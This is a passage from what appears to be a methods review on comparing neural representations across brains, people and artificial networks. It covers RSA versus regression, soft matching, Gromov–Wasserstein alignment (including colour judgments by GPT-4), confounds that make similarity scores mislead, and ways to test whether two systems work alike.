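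The responses were generated in three ways. The first was a weighted sum of ten features. The second used multidimensional scaling to turn the correlation distances between items into a map, then took each item's position along the map's main axis. The third passed that position through an S-shaped curve. The table shows how often each method chose the right model, with RSA based on correlation distance. Guessing would be right half the time.

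| Source of the responses | Regression | RSA, Pearson | RSA, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | 94.2% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| Position on the map | 97.1% | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Position after the S-shaped curve | 95.9% | 99.0% | 99.3% |

Regression was significantly better than Spearman RSA for the weighted sum, and both forms of RSA were significantly better than regression for the S-shaped curve. The other differences from regression were not significant, partly because the scores were close to 100%. With only 100 items, Pearson RSA was correct 95.6% of the time for positions on the map, compared with 87.3% for regression.

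Each method did best when its assumptions matched how the responses arose. Gao and colleagues built the map from correlation distances, which gave RSA with the same formula an advantage. When they used Euclidean distance with Pearson correlation instead, accuracy fell to 85.4% for positions on the map and 83.4% for the S-shaped curve.

RSA was also more sensitive to irrelevant features, because fixed RSA includes every feature in the distances. When the researchers raised the correlations among the ten unused features from 0.2 to 0.8 for the weighted sum, the accuracy of Pearson RSA fell from 91.6% to 76.1%, while that of regression hardly changed. However, adding 40 irrelevant features that were independent of one another raised RSA's accuracy to 98.5% and lowered that of regression to 90.0%.

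Gao and colleagues also simulated fMRI data with 121 voxels and replaced only one feature in the rival model. They included pattern component modelling (PCM), which calculates how probable the measured patterns would be if the covariances between items followed the model's. With 200 items and high noise, the results were:

| Noise | Regression | RSA, correlation distance | PCM |
|---|---|---|---|
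| Independent across voxels | 92.3% | 91.4% | 94.7% |
| Shared by neighbouring voxels | 86.5% | 88.2% | 98.4% |

In this test, the researchers gave PCM an estimate of the noise covariance that they did not give to regression. The same estimate helped crossnobis, the cross-validated Mahalanobis distance. With shared noise, crossnobis raised the accuracy of RSA to 66.5%, from 59.8% with squared Euclidean distance. Both were well below the 88.2% for correlation distance. The crossnobis comparison also used a different distance for the model's features, so the brain distances alone do not explain the gap. Still, the result shows that unbiased distance estimates do not guarantee the best choice between models.

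Fitting weights made the models' predictions correlate better with the data but did not make it easier to identify the true model. With 200 items and low, independent noise, voxel-encoding RSA raised the true model's correlation with the data from 0.37 to 0.62 and the rival's from 0.33 to 0.59. With high noise shared between voxels, it identified the true model 67.6% of the time, compared with 72.8% for fixed RSA. The rival shared most of its features with the true model, so fitting the weights could compensate for much of what it lacked.

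The last test used real data on how quickly people recognise 4,026 written words. All the methods ranked a model based on nine measures of word frequency above one based on nine emotional ratings. In random samples of 50 words, the frequency model ranked higher 99.0% of the time with regression and 98.2% with Pearson RSA using Euclidean distance, but only 72.8% with Pearson RSA using correlation distance. Correlation distance ignores each word's overall level across the nine measures, so it discards much of the difference between common and rare words. Nobody knows the true model for these data, so the percentages measure consistency rather than accuracy.

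Gao and colleagues conclude that neither regression nor RSA is generally better for choosing a model. A researcher with a theory about how features produce responses can use it to simulate data, with a realistic number of items and amount of noise, and see which method recovers the right model most often.

### Pairing single units

Encoding models can mix any number of units, so a good prediction does not show that two systems have similar individual units. Researchers can test this by pairing each unit with the unit in the other system whose responses to the same items correlate most closely with its own. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) compared two ways of pairing units in image-recognition networks. One-to-one matching gave every unit a different partner, while semi-matching let several units share a partner. Both usually gave the same pairs when the correlations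 were high. Where they differed, the one-to-one pairs were often much less correlated, perhaps because the networks used different numbers of units for the same kind of information.

Semi-matching favours large systems because they offer more possible partners. Khosla and Williams give an example in which two small networks have nothing in common and a larger one contains copies of the units in both. Each small network has a score of 1 with the large one, although the two small networks have a score of 0 with each other.

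Soft matching avoids this by making every unit in both systems count equally. If *r*ᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit *i* in one system and unit *j* in the other, the score is

max over *P* of Σ *P*ᵢⱼ*r*ᵢⱼ

where *P*ᵢⱼ is the weight on that pair and cannot be negative. If the systems have *N* and *M* units, the weights for each unit must add up to 1/*N* in the first system and 1/*M* in the second. The small and large networks then score 0.5, because half of the large network's units have no counterpart in the small one. If both systems have the same number of units, the best solution is a one-to-one pairing, and standard algorithms can find it without trying every possibility.

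The voxels and ratings of the four words have these correlations:

| | Alive | Graspable |
|---|---|---|
| Voxel 1 | 0.90 | −0.92 |
| Voxel 2 | −0.97 | 0.94 |
| Voxel 3 | 1.00 | −0.96 |

Each voxel has a weight of ⅓ to distribute, and each rating must receive ½. Voxel 3 therefore goes entirely to alive, voxel 2 goes entirely to graspable, and voxel 1 is split equally between them. The score is ⅓(1.00) + ⅓(0.94) + ⅙(0.90) + ⅙(−0.92) = 0.64. Matching each voxel to its best rating would give 0.95. The lower score reflects a real difference, since two of the three voxels have higher values for animals but only one of the two ratings does. The score depends on these proportions, so adding a voxel of either type would change it. Choosing the pairs and scoring them on the same items can exaggerate the match, so *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025)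 uses separate items for the two steps in its semi-matching score.

### Do different systems share preferred axes?

If only geometry matters, independently trained networks should arrange items similarly, but there is no particular reason to expect their units to be similar. Khosla and Williams tested this by gradually rotating one network's activation space in a random direction and measuring its soft-matching score with another network. If the original axes were arbitrary, the rotation should change the score little on average.

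Instead, the score fell steadily as the rotation increased. This happened in both early and late layers of networks trained to recognise small images, and between networks with different random starting weights, architectures or training images. The units were similar but not identical. CKA, Procrustes distance and RSA with Euclidean distance would have stayed the same throughout the rotation.

One likely reason is that many networks replace negative values with zero separately in each unit. This operation has a different effect after a rotation, so the next layer cannot simply undo the rotation. The axes may also reflect things that matter to humans, such as faces and food, but *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out that artificial networks also develop units selective for particular categories, without any information about how important those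 categories are to people.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, report that individuals also share such axes, as do brains and artificial networks trained on the same type of sensory input. They found that these axes reduce the number of active neurons and the wiring cost, and improve generalisation under biologically realistic constraints. Their conference abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how closely the axes agree.

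Khosla and Williams compared soft matching only with ridge regression in that analysis, so it may have separated the models and brain pathways better because it avoids flexible weights, not because of shared axes. Their brain data also came from voxels, so the result provides little evidence about the preferences of single neurons.

### Pairing items without their labels

All the methods so far require researchers to know which items correspond. Gromov–Wasserstein alignment removes the labels and searches for the pairing that best preserves the distances. If *D* and *D*′ are the two RDMs, it minimises

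Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

over all *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*. Γᵢₖ is the weight that links item *i* in one system to item *k* in the other, and every item has the same total weight. For a one-to-one pairing, the sum is proportional to the total squared difference between corresponding distances. The minimum is the Gromov–Wasserstein distance.

Researchers use the labels only afterwards, to calculate the matching rate, which is the percentage of items whose largest weight is on the same item in the other system. In the four-word example, with each system's squared distances scaled to a maximum of 1, the best one-to-one pairing swaps hammer and saw, so the matching rate is 50%.

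Trying every pairing soon becomes impossible, since 93 colours allow about 10¹⁴⁴ pairings. An algorithm instead starts with a rough set of weights and improves it in small steps. It may stop at a local optimum, where no small change helps but a very different pairing would be better. For example, it might pair all the animals with tools, and correcting one animal at a time would at first make the match worse. Researchers therefore run the search many times and keep the solution with the smallest Gromov–Wasserstein distance. They also make the search easier by adding a term that favours spreading the weights, and they try many strengths of this term.

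A better search does not help if the geometry is symmetric. Suppose red, yellow, green and blue form a perfect square in both systems. Turning or flipping the square gives eight pairings that preserve every distance, and only one of them is completely correct. A small distortion can then favour a wrong pairing. If the red–yellow and green–blue sides are 10% longer in one system, and the other two sides are 10% longer in the other, four pairings preserve every distance, but two match no colours correctly and two match only half. With the correct labels, the RDMs still correlate at 0.92. The distances may therefore fail to identify the items even when the RSA score is high, and a matching rate near zero does not mean that the geometries are unrelated.

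### Colour similarity in people and language models

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, used this method to study whether people's experiences of colour have the same structure. They collected similarity ratings of 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of whom probably had red–green deficiencies. Nobody rated more than 162 of the 4,371 pairs, so the researchers pooled the ratings within groups of 128 people. They repeated each comparison with 20 random selections of people. The correlations in the table come from one of these selections, and the other results are averages over all 20.

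| Groups compared | Correlation between RDMs | Matching rate | Correct colour among the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical and typical | 0.88 | 51% | 94% |
| Colour-blind and colour-blind | 0.91 | 57% | 95% |
| Typical and colour-blind | 0.66 | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 0 | 1.1% | 5.4% |

The distances alone were usually enough to identify a colour, or one close to it, within each type of colour vision but not between the two types, even though the RDMs of the two types were still substantially correlated. The researchers attribute the failure between types to local differences, since reds and greens were close together for colour-blind people and far apart for everyone else. In their simulations, pairs of RDMs with correlations of about 0.7 had matching rates ranging from chance to nearly perfect.

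*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2023) compared the same human data with ratings from two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models rated every pair of colours from their hex codes, the six-character codes used on web pages, and the researchers averaged five ratings of each pair. They also tested two standard colour spaces, RGB, which describes the mixture of red, green and blue light, and LAB, designed to reflect how people see differences between colours.

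| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Spearman correlation | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |

LAB had a higher correlation than GPT-3.5 but a lower matching rate. GPT-4's correlation was only slightly higher than LAB's, yet the method correctly matched 85 of GPT-4's 93 colours and only four of LAB's. The models' answers were therefore not simply copies of distances in these colour spaces. A version of GPT-4 that was given patches of colour instead of codes had a slightly lower matching rate than the text version.

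The 91.4% result does not mean that GPT-4 agrees with people better than people agree with one another. The comparison with GPT-4 used ratings from all 426 people, with up to about 16 ratings per pair of colours. The groups of 128 people had at most about five ratings per pair, so their RDMs were much noisier. The researchers also fitted a 20-dimensional space to the group ratings before calculating distances, but averaged the ratings directly for the comparison with GPT-4.

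Noise can also look like a difference between groups. Moriguchi and colleagues found subtle differences between children's and adults' colour judgments. In *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, Bosten and Franklin (2025) show that greater noise in the younger children's data could explain the apparent changes with age.

Even a perfect match would not show that two people have the same experiences. Kawakita and colleagues treat a matching structure as necessary but not sufficient for this, and they do not conclude that GPT-4 experiences colour. The philosopher Keith Allen makes the same point about language models in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*.

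### Objects, materials and emotions

Larger and more varied sets of items are harder to align. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) compared vision networks with human judgments of the 1,854 THINGS objects. A version of CLIP, which learns from images with captions, matched 26.2% of the objects correctly, or about 486. A SimCLR network, which learns from images alone, matched none. Chance is about 0.05%, so many individual objects could be identified from CLIP's geometry, even though most were paired wrongly. The two networks also differ in architecture and training images, so this comparison does not show that captions caused the difference.

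In *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception*, people's visual judgments of materials and their verbal descriptions aligned by broad category but not item by item. An RSA score could be significant in such a case without showing that the finer structure differs.

The method also depends on how each system uses its scale, because it compares the sizes of distances rather than their ranks. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025) corrects for this when comparing people with language models that accept images or video. Before the alignment, it replaces each similarity in one set with the value of the same rank in the other, so that both sets have the same distribution. This keeps the similarities in the same order and does not use the labels.

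*It's a (Blind) Match!* (2025) applies the same idea to vision and language models, trying to match each image to its text without any known pairs. The overlap between the models' nearest neighbours fell steadily as the researchers shuffled more of the correct pairs. This is encouraging because no search could find the correct pairing if wrong ones generally preserved the geometry better. The study also lists other search algorithms for this type of problem, including one that repeatedly swaps two items.

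### Choosing a method

The choice depends on what the researcher already knows about the two systems and what kind of link would answer the question.

| Method | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| RSA | Do the two systems space the same items in a similar way? |
| Encoding model | Can weighted sums of one system's units predict the other's responses to new items? |
| Hyperalignment | Can a rotation turn one person's response patterns into another's? |
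| Feature-reweighted RSA | Would the distances agree if some features counted more than others? |
| Soft matching | Do the systems have single units that respond to the items in the same way? |
| Gromov–Wasserstein alignment | Are the distances alone enough to tell which item is which? |

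## How a high or low score can mislead

Two systems can have a high RSA score even if they use different features of the items, because the score compares the geometries and not the features that produced them. Systems that behave the same way can also have a low score, because many geometries can support the same behaviour.

### Different features with the same geometry

Suppose one system responds only to how shiny an object is and another only to its shape. Balloons and light bulbs are both glossy and round, while dogs are neither. Both systems will place the balloon near the light bulb and far from the dog, so their RDMs match even though the systems respond to different features. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues call this a mimic effect in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022). It requires more than an ordinary confound because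 the unwanted feature must reproduce the distances between categories, not just distinguish them.

Two systems can match on one set of items but not on another. One simulation compared a system whose similarities depended on the straight-line distance between items in a two-dimensional space with one whose similarities depended on the angle between them as seen from the origin. When the items clustered around (1, 8) and (8, 1), the clusters were well separated in both distance and angle, and the two geometries correlated strongly. When the items clustered around (1, 1) and (8, 8), the clusters were far apart but in the same direction from the origin, and the correlation between the same two systems was low.

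The researchers then trained copies of VGG-16, an image-recognition network, on photographs of ten kinds of object. One copy learned from ordinary photographs, and the others from photographs with a single added pixel whose position indicated the category. For some of these others, the researchers chose the ten pixel positions so that the distances between them had a Spearman correlation above 0.90 with the normal network's distances between categories. For the rest, the correlation was near zero or negative. All the pixel-trained networks classified perfectly with the pixel and close to chance without it, so they relied on the pixel rather than the objects.

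When the test photographs contained the pixel, networks trained with the matching positions scored close to the noise ceiling in RSA comparisons with the normal network. Networks trained with the other arrangements scored much lower. Without the pixel, all the scores were low.

Dujmović and colleagues repeated this with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of two macaques shown 3,200 pictures from eight categories. They used a five-by-five-pixel patch as the clue and positioned it to mimic the monkeys' RDM. Networks that relied on the patch matched monkey IT as well as a normally trained network did.

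For human IT, they used the 92 pictures from the comparison of monkeys and humans. This time they placed the pixels by hand instead of fitting their positions to the brain data. They tried five arrangements, all of which put animate categories close together and faces close together. The resulting networks again matched IT as well as a normally trained network did, while random positions gave significantly lower scores. Any feature whose distances follow the same hierarchy of categories could therefore produce the match. This makes the problem more realistic, since dogs and cats resemble each other in colour, texture and shape more than either resembles an aeroplane.

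The monkeys and people had seen the pictures without the added clues. The simulations show that a high score is possible without shared features, but not that a confound explains any published match. The researchers acknowledge this, but they also call mistaken inferences from high scores "probable", which goes further than their evidence.

Some evidence suggests that the pictures shown to the monkeys contain a real confound. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, studied how well networks predict the same IT recordings and found that a good proportion of the predictive accuracy came from the backgrounds of the images rather than the objects. They did not test RSA scores, but a background that varies with the object could affect those too.

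### Better items and competing models

Defenders of RSA usually argue that geometry is worth measuring even if it does not identify a mechanism. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* points out that, once the noise is equal in all directions, the distances capture the information that any weighted sum of the units could extract. To find out which features matter, researchers can compare several explicit models on items for which their predictions differ.

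A better set of items can separate shininess from shape. Suppose a study uses ten glossy round objects and ten matte long ones, and sets the distance between two objects on each feature to 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The RDMs for shininess and shape are then identical. If the study instead uses five glossy round, five glossy long, five matte round and five matte long objects, the correlation between the two RDMs is −0.06. A brain region that responds to shape will then match the shape RDM much better than the shininess RDM.

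Competing models may still make similar predictions for photographs. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* used RSA to compare nine computer-vision networks of 8 to 201 layers with human IT. As the title suggests, very different networks can all do well. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte therefore designed "controversial stimuli", images for which models make contrasting predictions. Dujmović and colleagues also recommend these, so critics and defenders largely agree on using them. They disagree more about how much to conclude from studies that have not.

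Comparing competing models helps only if the researcher has thought of the right features. For example, comparing a shape model with a colour model won't show that a brain region responds to backgrounds.

### One distinction can carry the match

Two systems can also match because they share one large distinction and little else. Suppose the items are ten animals and ten tools, and in each system the distance between an animal and a tool is on average 2 units larger than the distance between two items in the same category. All other variation is random, with a standard deviation of 1, and unrelated between the systems. The expected Pearson correlation between the RDMs is 0.50, even though the similarities among animals and among tools are unrelated between the systems. Calculating the correlation within each category would reveal this, as it did in part for monkeys and humans.

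The distinction may be a matter of degree. Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025), in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, tested concreteness, which is how far people can experience what a word refers to through the senses. They chose 40 German nouns that were related in meaning but varied in concreteness. Forty people each judged 247 triplets in the odd-one-out task, together covering all 9,880 possible triplets once. The instructions did not mention concreteness, and the participants rated how concrete each word was afterwards.

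All the word vectors were static and came from fastText, a similar method called word2vec, and layer 0 of the language models BERT and GPT-2. The table gives the Spearman correlations between RDMs.

| Source of vectors | With people's odd-one-out choices | With their concreteness ratings |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| fastText | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| BERT large | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| BERT base | 0.24 | 0.16 |
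| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.06 (not significant) |

To see how much of the match depended on concreteness, Iaia and colleagues trained a ridge regression on several hundred other words to predict each word's vector from its concreteness. They subtracted its predictions from the vectors of the 40 nouns and calculated new RDMs from what remained. The correlations with people's choices fell by 20.6% on average. The largest drop was 26%, for word2vec, which would reduce its correlation from 0.53 to about 0.39. Removing word frequency, word length or similarity in spelling never lowered a correlation by more than 7.6%.

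Concreteness therefore mattered more than the other features, but about four-fifths of the original correlation remained without it. This does not support the abstract's conclusion that people and models converge on concreteness "but not on other dimensions". Some of the remaining correlation could still reflect concreteness, because the subtraction removes only linear effects. But the researchers chose the nouns to vary in concreteness, which probably made it matter more than it would in an ordinary selection of words. They also matched many of the words for length and frequency, so those features had less chance to matter.

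Concreteness is hard to separate from imageability (how easily a word brings an image to mind) because the two correlated at 0.93 for these nouns. Removing imageability reduced the scores less than removing concreteness did, but the high correlation makes this weak evidence about which one people use.

### Partial correlation and its limits

Researchers can remove a known feature's influence from the RDMs instead of changing the vectors. Lu and Golomb (2025) used this method in *Human EEG and artificial neural networks reveal disentangled representations and processing timelines* to separate an object's real size from its distance and its retinal size (how large it appears in the picture). These are easily confused, because if an apple and a basketball look equally large in two photographs, the basketball must be further away.

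The researchers analysed EEG recordings from ten people who each saw 200 photographs of objects 80 times. For every 10 milliseconds, they measured the dissimilarity of two photographs as the accuracy with which a classifier could tell them apart using signals from 17 electrodes at the back of the head. Three other RDMs contained the differences between the objects in real size, retinal size and depth. Real size came from other people's ratings, and retinal size was the object's diagonal in pixels. Depth was the real-size rating divided by the retinal size.

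The researchers used partial correlation, as in fusion, but with ranks and with two controls instead of one. For real size, the controls are retinal size and depth. The result shows whether pairs that differ more in real size than expected from the controls also differ more in the EEG than expected from the controls.

| Feature | Significant match before control | Significant match after control | Average peak after control |
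|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 60–130 ms and 180–230 ms | 60–130 ms and 270–300 ms | 87 ms |
| Retinal size | 70–210 ms | 90–200 ms | 138 ms |
| Real size | 90–120 ms and 170–240 ms | 170–240 ms | 206 ms |

Without the control for retinal size and depth, the brain would have seemed to represent real size from 90 milliseconds. The control removed that early match, so those two properties probably accounted for it.

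Partial correlation removes only what the control RDMs measure, and here the measure of depth is doubtful. Lu and Golomb call it a proxy because nobody judged how far away the objects were. The size ratings it uses are also on a logarithmic scale, with averages from 100 for a grain of sand to 423 for a subway. If both looked equally large in a photograph, the formula would put the subway only about four times as far away as the grain of sand. Differences in this measure therefore depend much more on retinal size than differences in true distance would, so the early "depth" response could partly reflect some aspect of retinal size that the control did not remove.

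A score can also reflect unmeasured features. Large objects include many vehicles and small ones include many foods, so a brain response to either category could look like a response to size. Lu and Golomb partly addressed this with word2vec vectors for the objects' names. Real size explained some of the EEG data that these vectors did not, but the two also explained a substantial part jointly. No formula can determine whether that shared part reflects a response to size or to meaning. Controlling for meaning removes the shared part entirely, which could hide a real response to size.

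The method also gives a rough check on the concreteness study. The fastText RDM correlated with people's choices at 0.51 and with rated concreteness at 0.30. People's choices correlated with concreteness at 0.53, after control for frequency, length and spelling. Treating this as the ordinary correlation, the partial correlation between fastText and people's choices is

(0.51 − 0.53 × 0.30) / √[(1 − 0.53²)(1 − 0.30²)] = 0.43

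This is about 15% below the original 0.51, so it also suggests that most of the match does not depend on concreteness.

### Matches produced by the order of the task

In fMRI, an RDM can contain structure that comes from neither the items nor the brain. In *Representational structure or task structure?*, Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) analysed data from a decision-making task with 16 situations, some of which often followed certain others. Response patterns in orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, formed three groups that matched the structure of the task. The researchers then replaced the brain data with random numbers and repeated the analysis. The similarities computed from noise explained 84% of the variance in those computed from the real data, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points.

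The cause is the regression that estimates a response pattern for each item. If *U* is the covariance between the items' true patterns, the covariance between the estimated patterns is

*U* + (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*CX*(*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹

where *X* holds the predicted time courses, as before, and *C* describes how the noise at one moment relates to the noise at others. Even if the noise is independent over time with variance σ², the second term is still σ²(*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹. This depends on when the items appeared.

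Suppose dog and cat often appear one after the other, so that their predicted time courses overlap:

*X*ᵀ*X* = [1, 0.6; 0.6, 1], so (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹ = [1.56, −0.94; −0.94, 1.56]

The noise in the two estimated patterns has a correlation of −0.94/1.56 = −0.6 (covariance divided by variance), because the regression divides the overlapping signal between the items, so attributing more to one leaves less for the other. If neither item produced a response, the expected correlation distance (1 minus the correlation) would therefore be about 1.6, compared with about 1 if their time courses did not overlap. In real scans, slow drift can have the opposite effect and lower the distance.

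The bias is especially misleading when the hypothesis concerns the order of the task. If a researcher predicts that the brain groups situations that follow one another, the bias can produce the predicted geometry. It also appears in every region with similar noise, so the RDMs of two regions can match even if neither region represents anything. Brain regions also share fluctuations unrelated to the items. Cai and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the RDMs of different regions were much more alike when calculated from the same trials than from separate ones.

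Skipping the regression does not remove the bias that task timing and noise create in the similarities. In one test, researchers took scans of people at rest, treated them as if the task had been running, and used the raw signal six seconds after each imaginary event. The expected bias explained 51% of the variance in the resulting similarities.

Using a well-balanced random order or comparing patterns from separate runs reduces the bias. But correlations between runs are too low, because noise still inflates the variances in the denominator. Cai and colleagues propose Bayesian RSA, which estimates *U* directly from the scanner signal instead of estimating the patterns first. It works within a single run and greatly reduces the bias, though some remains when the signal is very weak.

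### The same function with different geometries

Low scores are also ambiguous. A linear network with one hidden layer multiplies its input by a set of weights *W*₁ to get the hidden values, then multiplies these by *W*₂ to get the output. For any invertible matrix *Q*,

(*W*₂*Q*⁻¹)(*QW*₁) = *W*₂*W*₁

so changing the hidden values by *Q* makes no difference to the output if the next weights undo the change. Suppose two networks classify dog, cat and hammer. One output distinguishes animals from tools, and the other distinguishes the two animals.

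| Item | Hidden values, network A | Hidden values, network B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 1) | (2, 10) |
| cat | (2, −1) | (2, −10) |
| hammer | (−2, 0) | (−2, 0) |

Network B is the same as network A except that it multiplies the second hidden value by 10 and divides that value's outgoing weight by 10, so both networks always give the same answers. The squared distances for dog–cat, dog–hammer and cat–hammer are 4, 17 and 17 in network A, but 400, 116 and 116 in network B. The Pearson correlation between these two sets of distances is −1, the lowest possible score.

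Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every set of weights that solves a given task equally well in such networks. If nothing else constrains the weights, the hidden patterns can have nearly any geometry, and in one solution they form the shape of an elephant. When the researchers moved at random among these unconstrained solutions, the RSA scores between networks fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function.

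The task determines the RDM if the weights must also be as small as possible overall, or if the hidden values and outgoing weights must be as small as possible. These two requirements generally lead to different RDMs, so two networks that compute the same function can each have a perfectly stable geometry and still not match perfectly. Networks with identical hidden patterns can also compute different functions, because their outgoing weights may differ.

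Separate brains and networks often do match, possibly because they have to keep working when their connection weights change at random. Braun and colleagues found that resistance to such changes determines the geometry, while good performance on new data and resistance to noisy inputs do not. At the noise levels they chose, the extra error grows with the sum of the squared hidden values and squared outgoing weights. In the example, this sum is 14 + 2 = 16 for network A and 212 + 1.01 = 213 for network B, so the same noise would increase B's error much more.

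The theory shows which solutions exist but does not predict which ones training will find. The researchers also trained a nonlinear network on handwritten digits from small initial weights, and the geometry of its hidden patterns reflected the ten digits. They could then rearrange those patterns for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing how the network classified any training image. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an arrangement, so a low score between two trained networks may still reveal something about how they differ.

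### Easy features can hide hard ones

Ordinary training can also make a score misleading. *Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which networks learned two unrelated classifications of the same 32 binary inputs. The easy one depended on one input, and the hard one depended on whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, including for new examples.

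In the last hidden layer, the easy classification explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. The final step was the same for both, so this difference did not reflect how much each classification mattered to the network's behaviour.

RSA exaggerates this difference, much as CKA does. Suppose each classification divides the items in half and contributes to the squared distances in proportion to its variance, and the easy one has 10 times the variance of the hard one. If nothing else affects the distances, the expected Pearson correlation between the squared distances of a network that does both tasks and those of an easy-only network is about 0.995. With a hard-only network, it is about 0.10. Real networks trained on both tasks also looked very similar to easy-only networks and very different from hard-only ones. Hard-only networks were not especially similar to one another,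 although they had all learned the same task.

Lampinen and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that networks usually learn easy features first. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap. The second is that a hard feature can have several internal forms that no linear formula can convert into one another. Different networks may use different forms, which lowers the match between them.

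This also complicates the noise ceiling, which is the highest score any model is expected to reach given how much individuals differ. If two people compute the same thing in incompatible ways, their RDMs will differ on it, and a model could reach the ceiling without computing it. In one set of experiments, networks trained on several hard tasks matched one another less well than they matched networks trained on several easy tasks, even though the easy-task networks could not do the hard tasks. It is still unclear how strongly brains favour easy features in this way.

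### Testing whether two systems work alike

A high score is evidence that two systems arrange a particular set of items similarly. To claim that they use the same features, researchers need to change those features and see whether both systems respond in the same way. Removing the pixel from the test images showed which networks relied on it. Lu and Golomb also removed the backgrounds from their photographs before giving them to two image networks. The match with depth disappeared from the early layers, while the match with real size remained in the late layers. The EEG participants never saw the altered photographs, so it is unknown whether their brain responses would have changed in the same way.

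Before running such an experiment, researchers can use simulations like those of Gao and colleagues to check whether their analysis could tell the candidate models apart. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) describes this as the gold standard, but notes that comparisons of artificial networks with brains have mostly used simulations without noise. If the wrong model often scores highest in the simulations, a small lead in real data is only weak evidence that the leading model is the right one.

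Researchers can also change an artificial network's hidden values directly. If removing the direction that separates animals from tools makes the network confuse them, the network was using that direction. Lampinen and colleagues warn that researchers usually choose which directions to change with methods that favour high variance. In their example, such a method would find the easy classification, and changing the network would confirm that it matters. The network would still do the hard classification, but researchers would notice only if they had tested for it. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend describing a system's behaviour as fully as possible, across varied conditions, and then looking for the internal features behind each part of it.
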